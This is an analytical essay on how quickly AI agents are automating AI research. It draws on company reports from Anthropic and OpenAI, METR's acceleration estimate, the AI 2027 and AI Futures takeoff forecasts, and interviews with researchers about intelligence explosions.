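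A hundred copies could include a few that persisted with a better idea, which might help if something could reliably pick out those few. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents access to AI reviewers, whose final criticisms matched many of the human experts' own, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers deserved rejection, so nobody knows whether the reviewers can tell good research from bad or would have rejected anything. If they can tell the difference, a developer could run many copies, discard the bad papers and train future models on the verdicts.

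Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software went wrong in nearly all the same ways. None of the runs used GPT-6, so the results may not hold for the best current systems.

A larger study had similar results. Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, gave agents the background to 152 papers chosen for talks at another leading conference and compared the agents' decisions with the human researchers'. Across 456 runs, the agents often failed to reach the key decisions. Similarity is an imperfect measure, because an agent might make a different decision that is just as good, but it allows a much larger sample than asking authors to review papers one at a time.

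### A large job that divided well

AI agents have been able to share at least one very large software engineering job. Jarred Sumner ported Bun, a program he created for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He worked with about 50 automated workflows of AI agents and no other engineers.

A port suits parallel work for reasons mostly unrelated to the agents' ability. The old program already defines what each part of the new one should do, so agents can translate different files without first agreeing on a design. Checking is also largely automatic. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code with certain kinds of error, and the tests written for the old version show whether the new one behaves the same way.

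Automatic checks matter more as a job gets longer. Liang calculates that an agent which gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If a test catches a mistake, the agent can repeat that step, and the mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the work. Without tests, a person has to check at intervals, and the number of checks grows with the size of the job.

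Liang classifies work by how novel it is and how easily a machine can verify it. A port is routine and easy to verify, and he expects agents to handle such work alone. A new algorithm with a good set of tests is also easy to verify, but the tests only show whether an answer is correct, and someone still has to think of it. The old version of Bun also provided the answers, which makes a port an unusually favourable case.

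Sumner's project had no comparison group, so it can't show whether five workflows would have taken ten times as long or 500 would have finished in a day. Some of the time presumably went to decisions that affected the whole program and to faults that appeared only when the translated parts ran together.

AI companies have plenty of similar work, such as rewriting training code for a new type of chip or making an existing program use less memory. Copies of even a moderately good agent could take over most of it.

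## Measurements inside AI companies

AI companies are the only places where AI systems do AI research every day and on a large scale, so their records are the best evidence of the order in which events are happening. Good expected one superhuman designer first and many later. Anthropic and OpenAI already run very large numbers of AI systems as researchers, although no single system yet designs AI better than the best human.

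### How much of the work AI systems do

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, the two levels that matter most at present are AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and AL4, the "leads" level, where it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

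According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built this index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work. These ratings could be too high or too low. A model may give other models too much credit, and written records may leave out the thinking a person did before handing over a task. But if Anthropic rated both months the same way, a constant bias can't explain a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

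Claude doesn't make research much faster just by leading a quarter of the work. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work without using any staff time, and nothing else changed, the staff would get through about 1.35 times as much (1/0.74). Any larger gain has to come from the tasks that people still direct closely.

Anthropic also counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. If they ran around the clock, their running time would equal 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day, or 45 for every researcher at a company with 2,000 researchers.

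OpenAI instead adds up how long its agents run. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation by mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked.

OpenAI's spending figures give a rough idea of what an agent costs in practice. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day, and a tenth of researchers use more than $7,000. The average is therefore at least $940, because a tenth use at least $7,000 and another four tenths use at least $600. Dividing by 3.1 gives at least $300 per agent-workday, about 30 times the $10 calculated earlier from GPT-6 Sol's prices. An agent may do more than a day of human work in eight hours, so this isn't a direct estimate of m, the factor by which a researcher-day costs more than Chan and colleagues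 assumed. But if m were already 30, OpenAI's 20 million researcher-equivalents would fall to about 670,000.

The most widely quoted figures are about code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

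### What the agents still need people for

OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning accounts for very little of what the agents write, although people now use them more for other kinds of work.

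Anthropic's tests show the same unevenness. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. On this narrow task, a single AI system is already well ahead of a skilled person, though Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

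Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a person had taken an unproductive direction. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

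The researchers had chosen moments when the person made a poor decision. On another 127 moments, when the person's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If those rates are typical, Mythos Preview would beat the person overall only if more than two thirds of the person's decisions were poor, and a good researcher presumably does better than that. Neither company has therefore shown that a single system has crossed the individual threshold for AI research as a whole. The systems still appear to fall short in choosing what to do.

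### From more output to faster progress

Producing more of one thing often just moves the bottleneck elsewhere. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and employees came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

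AI can sometimes remove the new bottleneck too. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at several teams' sessions for helping researchers with faulty experiments, and one team has stopped holding them because agents now do much of the troubleshooting.

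Some of the additional work also has little to do with the next model. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's services a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But without Claude, Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to it. Counting it as four years of labour would exaggerate how much Claude sped up AI research.

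Staff estimates of their own productivity have this problem too. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than with no AI at all, on work they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company thinks was somewhat too high. By the autumn, employees with access to its most capable internal model reported about twelve times as much in informal Slack polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

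Researchers also disagree about how much a rise in staff productivity speeds up a company's overall progress, since experiments and training runs still take time and chips. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take around forty times the productivity, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough, and interprets the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight times. The table shows how much faster progress would be under each estimate if the staff's claim of twelve times were accurate, assuming that progress rises as a fixed power of labour productivity.

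| Estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Overall speed-up if labour is 12 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research author | 5 times | 2.9 times |
| AI Futures Project model | 8 times | 2.3 times |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 1.6 times |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best outside measurement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, including scores for unreleased models. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

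METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Every prediction in the table falls within that range, so the measurement can't show which one is right.

The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable analyses of the scores, and is 1.4 times when every developer's models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is only the scores catching up with the models' true ability. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which do not include setting research directions, the weakest part of the agents' work.

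METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, although other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could help rivals go faster. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

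A twofold speed-up is small given 90,000 agent shifts a day. Suppose Anthropic had the invented company's research staff of 2,000, and that the parallel penalty λ were 0.5. Doubling the pace would then take four times as much research labour, so the agents would be adding the equivalent of 6,000 people even if they caused the whole acceleration. Each shift would do about a fifteenth of a researcher's daily work. A different staff size or λ would change the fraction, but tens of thousands of agents are not doing the work of tens of thousands of researchers.

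The agents might be better than this suggests if a shortage of chips is holding them back. In August, OpenAI accidentally ran something close to a test of that possibility. After finding signs that its unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it allowed researchers to run the model only in more secure environments. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. About 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models.

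Researchers therefore had other experiments ready to fill most of the gap within a week, which suggests that OpenAI wants to run more experiments than its chips allow. The replacement experiments may have been less valuable, but they used chips that a larger workforce of agents would also need. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks disappear. At Anthropic, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but the analysis behind that finding is redacted.

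### Whether faster research leads to still faster research

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI making research go twice as fast, so that the company makes two years of progress in one. Over four months, the company's position on this threshold changed:

- In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.
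- In September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document published with the model), Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter commentary, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.
- On 9 November, in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that this model had not met the threshold either, "though this assessment is uncertain".
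- On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the two November statements can both be true, since one is about a single released model and the other is about where the company expects its research to go. The gap between them still matters for dating a threshold, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Outsiders who test public models may not learn that AI has crossed a threshold until months later.

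A company that doubles its pace of work has not necessarily started an intelligence explosion, because its pace might then stay level. In July 2026 Cunningham and colleagues judged that the self-improvement loop could not yet sustain itself, because each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by about 9 per cent and the loop needed 15 per cent. Chan and colleagues accept that judgement but think newer systems are probably approaching 15 per cent.

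The staff reports at Anthropic could provide a crude update. According to The Indian Express, the twelvefold productivity that employees reported was double what they had claimed a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Productivity doubles in about five points if it rises 15 per cent a point, and in about eight if it rises 9 per cent. The loop would therefore have passed Cunningham and colleagues' test if the newer internal model scored at most five points above Mythos 5, while a gap of eight points would mean that the gain per point had not changed since July.

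This calculation assumes that the staff exaggerated by the same factor both times and that a point on Anthropic's index is equivalent to a point on Epoch AI's. But Anthropic could easily do the calculation and publish the result, preferably with a better measure of productivity than a Slack poll.

### Many agents below the individual threshold

AI is still some way from the collective threshold, measured against Anthropic's own staff, although counting agents makes it seem to have overtaken them already. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, removing every agent would slow the company by about 40 per cent. Removing every person would leave nobody to choose the projects, and no measured part of the work yet runs without a human.

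AI agents might together outdo a company's research staff before any single system beats the best researcher. They would need less and less help and take over more of the work, even while the best person still had better judgement than any of them. Anthropic gives an argument that would support this. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents are good at. In the Anthropic experiment on supervising a strong model with a weaker one, a team of agents scored far higher than two human researchers.

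For this to happen, the agents would have to make up for weaker judgement by trying more things, which works when each trial uses few chips. When each trial takes a large share of the company's chips, a researcher who can pick the right trial in advance is more useful than a thousand agents who can't. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that chips are already scarce.

Capability may instead be the missing part. If so, more copies of today's models won't get a company to the collective threshold, because they all lack the same thing. The company would have to wait for a model with better judgement. Once it had one, it could run the new model on the chips that run its current agents. It would already have the platform and monitoring for tens of thousands of agents, and staff used to working with them. If the new model needed 45 times as much computing power as today's agents, Anthropic's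 90,000 daily shifts would fall to 2,000, still enough to match the invented company's staff in number. A company would therefore reach the two thresholds at almost the same time.

At OpenAI, humans intervene and agents do little planning, which fits this second account better. But researchers may keep the planning for themselves because they enjoy it or don't yet trust the agents with it, so this evidence isn't conclusive. Scores on Anthropic's test of judgement also improved steadily over five months, which might mean that a single system and the whole workforce approach their thresholds gradually and at about the same time.

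People may also remain necessary for longer than in either account. Anthropic considers a case where Claude never develops good research taste. People would then spend most of their time choosing directions while Claude did everything else, and each researcher would direct far more work than before. Research could become several times faster without AI crossing either threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* implies the same for a company that never automates the last few tasks.

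### What companies would have to publish

Almost all the public evidence about automated AI research comes from what *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, calls "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies themselves. Their figures are hard to compare because they choose different statistics. Anthropic reports the share of work that AI leads, while OpenAI reports how often people step in.

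Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on what slows AI progress, how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient and what fraction of research contributions AI produces. They also ask how companies divide their research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu had to guess part of that division, and the guess may affect their conclusion about whether thinking can replace experiments.

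Estimating the interval would take a few more numbers:

- the computing cost of a day's research by the best internal model, which determines how many copies a company could run;
- the generation time, which sets the shortest wait if copying isn't enough;
- the rate of human intervention for tasks of each length, measured the same way at every company, and especially for choosing what to work on;
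- the change in research output when a team gets more agents but no more chips for experiments.

To measure the last of these, a company would need a randomised trial like the one Cunningham and colleagues suggest, because its staff, chips and models all improve at once and its own trends can't separate their effects. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agent platforms are already large enough to run one.

Companies have good reason to keep some results private, since a detailed account of what speeds up research would help their rivals. Rivals would learn much less from most of these measurements. For the more sensitive ones, Chan and colleagues suggest reporting to governments and independent auditors, who could check the figures without publishing the methods behind them.

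## Forecasts and surveys about the interval

Companies have not published the figures needed to determine the length of the interval, so the available estimates rely on people's judgement. Forecasters have estimated the dates and durations of the stages of automated AI research, and interviewers have asked researchers what they expect. Most of this work concerns how fast AI will progress once it does the research, and little of it distinguishes the stage with one superhuman designer from the stage with many.

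### The takeoff forecast behind AI 2027

In AI 2027, the scenario that a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in nine months. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, explain that pace with four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.
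- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the whole research job, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above the company's median researcher, measured in doublings. If the best person is ten times as good as the median, the AI is a hundred times as good as the best person.
- An artificial superintelligence has a lead of that size at every cognitive task.

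The AI 2027 takeoff forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that the computing power for training then stops growing. For each step in AI capability, it estimates how long human staff would need without AI and how much AI would speed up the research. Getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher might take the staff four years without AI, about ten months if research went five times as fast, and about two months if it went 25 times as fast. A simulation that raises the speed-up gradually from five to 25 times gives a median of just under four months.

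| Milestone | Research speed-up | Time for humans alone to reach the next milestone | Forecast time to the next milestone (median) | 80% range of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years | 0.3 years | 0 to 0.95 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | 0.3 years | 0.04 to 56 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | 0.16 years | 0.01 to over 100 years |
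| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | – | – | – |

The very long upper ends come mainly from the human-only estimates, which run up to 380 years for the second step and a million years for the third. Other forecasters gave longer median estimates. Four forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years for the first step, and a group of three gave a median of one year for the second.

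The three medians in the table add up to about nine months, yet the median for the whole period is about a year. When forecasts have long tails, the median of the total usually differs from the sum of the medians. Suppose a milestone is equally likely to arrive in 2, 4 or 20 years, and the gap to the next is, independently, equally likely to be 0, 1 or 10 years. The median is four years for the first milestone and one year for the gap, but 12 years for the second milestone.

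Subtracting one published median date from another does not reliably give the forecaster's median for the interval. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland said his own median dates for the full automation of coding and for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks were about three years apart, but his median for the time between the two milestones was only about 1.25 years.

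Lifland also said the method's biggest weakness is that it's hard to know how to ask people about the human-only times. No staff has had to do research on a superhuman coder without using it. The four-year figure combines several guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise they expected it to lack some research skills. They guessed the staff could teach it these in about two years if the training cost no more than before, and in about five if it cost more or needed new scientific ideas. On this view the two milestones differ in capability, and more copies of the coder would not close the gap.

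### A milestone that already includes the copies

Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that does the job of the best human researcher but "30x faster and with 30x more agents". An AI company must be able to run all of these agents on 5 per cent of its computing power.

For a hypothetical company with 2,000 researchers, the milestone requires 60,000 agents, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best person. If the best person does the work of ten average researchers, the agents do the work of 18 million. A system that beat the best researcher wouldn't qualify if the company could afford to run only 200 copies. The forecast therefore gives no separate date for when an AI first beats the best individual researcher. Any system that reaches the milestone already outperforms the company's whole staff, so an interval measured from that point is zero by definition.

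The milestone is also much harder to reach than the collective threshold for one company. Chan and colleagues estimate 20 million researcher-equivalents, which scales down to about 2.3 million on 5 per cent of OpenAI's total computing power. The milestone requires 60,000 × 30, or 1.8 million, so a system that used twice as many tokens per researcher-day as they assumed would miss it. But if the system cost as much as a low-paid engineer, about 40 times what they assumed, the same chips could still supply about 57,000 researcher-equivalents, 28 times the staff.

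Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the leading company to have about nine times as many chips by 2027 as OpenAI had in the 2025 estimate. With the same staff, a system could then cost about 12 times what Chan and colleagues assumed and still qualify. But a company might have crossed both thresholds some time before it had a "superhuman AI researcher", and the forecast wouldn't show when it crossed either.

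### How much copying adds

The forecast is more useful for estimating what copies are worth once a company has them. To get the 25-fold speed-up, Kokotajlo and Lifland started with the human staff and changed one thing at a time:

1. Everyone works 30 times as fast. Research goes only about 7 times as fast, because the chips for experiments don't increase.
2. There are 30 times as many workers. This makes research another 3 times as fast.
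3. Every worker is as good as the company's best researcher, which adds a factor of 2.5.
4. The workers are mostly copies of one another and share blind spots, which roughly halves the pace.

The result is about 26, so 30 times the speed is worth more than twice as much as 30 times the number of workers. If 30 times as many workers triple the pace, the parallel penalty λ is log 3 / log 30, or about 0.32. The threefold figure came from brainstorming, though, and its range of 1.5 to 6 gives a λ of 0.12 to 0.53.

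They also tried listing the benefits of automated researchers separately and multiplying them together, but rejected the result, 417, as too high. Another method used a March 2024 survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how fast progress would be if they had 30 AI copies of each colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times today's pace, with an average of about 5. Adjusting for software progress and the quality of the copies raised this to 24.

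The agreement between 24 and 26 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5 for quality. Kokotajlo and Lifland got that factor by more than halving the median answer from a survey of eight people. The five employees considered what copying would be worth, but their survey assumed the copies were available from the start, so their answers don't help estimate how long it would take to get that many.

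### Revisions to the forecast

The AI Futures Project replaced this method in December 2025 and added a disclaimer that the old forecast had relied substantially on intuitive judgement. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the new method, which begins with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this stage as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

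An automated coder no longer has to be 30 times as fast or 30 times as numerous as the staff, so this milestone is close to a collective threshold for coding at one company. The next milestone is still a superhuman AI researcher, now defined as a system that has the research taste of the best human and makes all human researchers obsolete. The first condition is close to the individual threshold and the second is close to the collective one, so the new model also gives both thresholds the same date.

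The new model relies less on the number of AI copies and more on research judgement, or taste. Lifland recalled in AXRP's interview that unlimited coding labour would make software research only about 15 times as fast in the model, because the company would still be short of experiments and taste. Better taste makes every experiment more valuable. Suppose each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves taste enough to multiply research effort by 10^M, and the next tenfold gain requires 10^β times as much accumulated research. Progress accelerates if M is larger than β. The ratio M/β plays the same role as r, except that research effort grows through better taste instead of more copies.

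On Lifland's central settings, M was too small for improvements in taste alone to make successive doublings of the research speed-up faster. Each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the last, whereas in the AI 2027 forecast each took about 30 per cent less time. Doublings got faster in 38 per cent of the simulations. Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 60 per cent chance within three years. In the podcast, apparently recorded some months before its release in August 2026, he put his median at two years and thought there was about a one in five chance that it would take more than ten.

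*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) corrected an omission in the forecasting model, which had let AI benefit from better algorithms without spending time on training a new AI model. Counting that time made very fast takeoffs less likely, as expected from Ord's argument about generation times. Halstead suspects that real research has other unavoidable waits, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a six-month minimum for the time from an automated coder to AI at the level of top experts. He also limited how long takeoff could last in many of the simulations, because AI would probably speed up chip production too.

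The same update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If this holds for research in general, the individual threshold is closer than in the usual picture, where coding comes first and judgement much later. But good judgement is easiest for AI on checkable tasks, and Anthropic's models still lost most comparisons in which the human researcher had already made a strong choice. Lifland used the P-Zero results to set his estimate of how quickly taste improves about a tenth higher.

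### The group's record so far

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also compared AI 2027 with events, and judged that reality was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario was clearly wrong about some things, including how quickly the Chinese government would bring its AI companies together and how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

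This is a respectable record for a detailed scenario, but all the graded events come before the scenario's first superhuman coder. The record is therefore some reason to trust the group's sense of how quickly AI improves while people still lead the research, but almost no evidence about whether getting from one superhuman milestone to the next takes four months or four years.

The group has also changed its dates by large amounts. Its December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027, mostly because it corrected how the old model treated AI's help with research, not because of new evidence. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. As of late November, the AI Futures Project had published no forecast update since the one in August.

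The August forecast gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates a speed-up of 2 times today, assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and thinks an automated coder corresponds to about 20 times. That part must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. Staff surveys at Anthropic suggest a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would move the date to November 2027. But staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and the calculation assumes that their bias hasn't been growing.

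The earlier version, which relied on METR's time horizons, was much more sensitive to its assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing one assumption, about whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier, could move the predicted date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model treats coding and research taste as one skill, so it predicts when AI will automate research but not how fast progress will be afterwards.

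Kokotajlo says he trusts the AI Futures Model less on takeoff speed than on dates. In the model, early automation tends to go with fast takeoff, which he doubts. He thinks progress could be extremely fast if automation comes late, because companies will have accumulated a great deal of computing power and the first working methods will use it very wastefully. The interval could also be short in that case, since a company with a huge stock of chips might run thousands of copies of even a very inefficient designer on the first day.

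### Davidson's 2023 model

Before AI 2027, discussions of takeoff speed usually started from Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023. Its median estimate for the time from AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them was 2.9 years, with an 80 per cent interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

Davidson started with estimates of how much computation it would take to train an AI that could do every cognitive task, based partly on comparisons with the human brain. He then estimated how much less it would take to train one that could do 20 per cent of them. In his model, software and hardware research speeds up as AI takes over more of its tasks, so the remaining gap in computing power closes faster.

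Most of Davidson's 2.9 years is a forecast of how long the capability gap takes to close before the interval starts. The span begins when AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks, and such an AI can't do an AI researcher's whole job, let alone do it better than the best person. If it could also do a fifth of the tasks in AI research, even unlimited copies would multiply research capacity by only about 1.8 on Tadepalli's central assumptions. AI reaches the individual threshold near the end of the span, once it can do every part of the research job.

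Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040 with its original settings. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that updating the model for this gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This update doesn't test the model's 2.9-year span, because the span depends on how AI speeds up research as it automates more tasks.

GATE, Epoch AI's later model, uses the same approach to work out when AI could do everything. Neither model's developers claim it handles progress after full automation well. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) covers that period. It converts every improvement in software into an equivalent number of extra parallel workers, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks better research taste is a more natural measure.

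The choice of unit affects what a forecast implies about the interval. If software gains are equivalent to extra workers, a first designer that is expensive to run can't match the staff until it is cheap enough to run in large numbers. If the gains come mainly from taste, a few copies might be enough.

### What researchers said in interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left them, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, whether companies would keep their best research models to themselves, and what governments should do.

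Most participants expected AI to go gradually from coding assistant to independent researcher, but they disagreed about how hard this would be. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would need new ideas. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Twenty participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

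Each side had an explanation for the split. Company researchers said they had watched confident predictions about AI's limits fail year after year. Some academics said their profession rewards scepticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion could damage a career. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Company researchers themselves mentioned that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the companies.

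Computing power was the most frequently mentioned obstacle, coming up in 11 interviews, followed by data, in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder. Two of them thought the hard part was checking ideas, since AI can already generate plenty. If they are right, more copies of an AI would produce more ideas than anyone could judge, and the interval would last until a model could recognise the good ones.

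Field and colleagues' list of questions includes nothing about the time from one superhuman system to many. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process needs no people. That definition, like Good's argument, leaves out how many systems do the developing. One company researcher came close to the question by describing automated AI research as an increase in the labour supply. The researcher expected a gradual change and thought others were wrong to imagine that someone would one day switch it on.

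The sample also limits what can be concluded from the study's numbers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who accepted. They found some participants through papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal recommendations, so people who took the subject seriously were probably overrepresented. Claude sorted participants into the categories used in the study's charts, and one researcher did the rest of the coding. The interviews took place before the large increase in agents' share of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI, so some participants may have changed their minds.

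Of the 20 participants with a clear view on how companies would use a system that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep it internal and a fifth expected them to release it. In ten interviews, people mentioned that chips used to serve customers aren't available for research. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. At the engineer's pay used earlier, the computing would cost $40 to $80 per researcher-day, four to eight times the $10 calculated from GPT-6 Sol's prices. The suggestion was an offhand illustration, but at that cost, a company using all its inference chips could do the work of its own staff thousands of times over.
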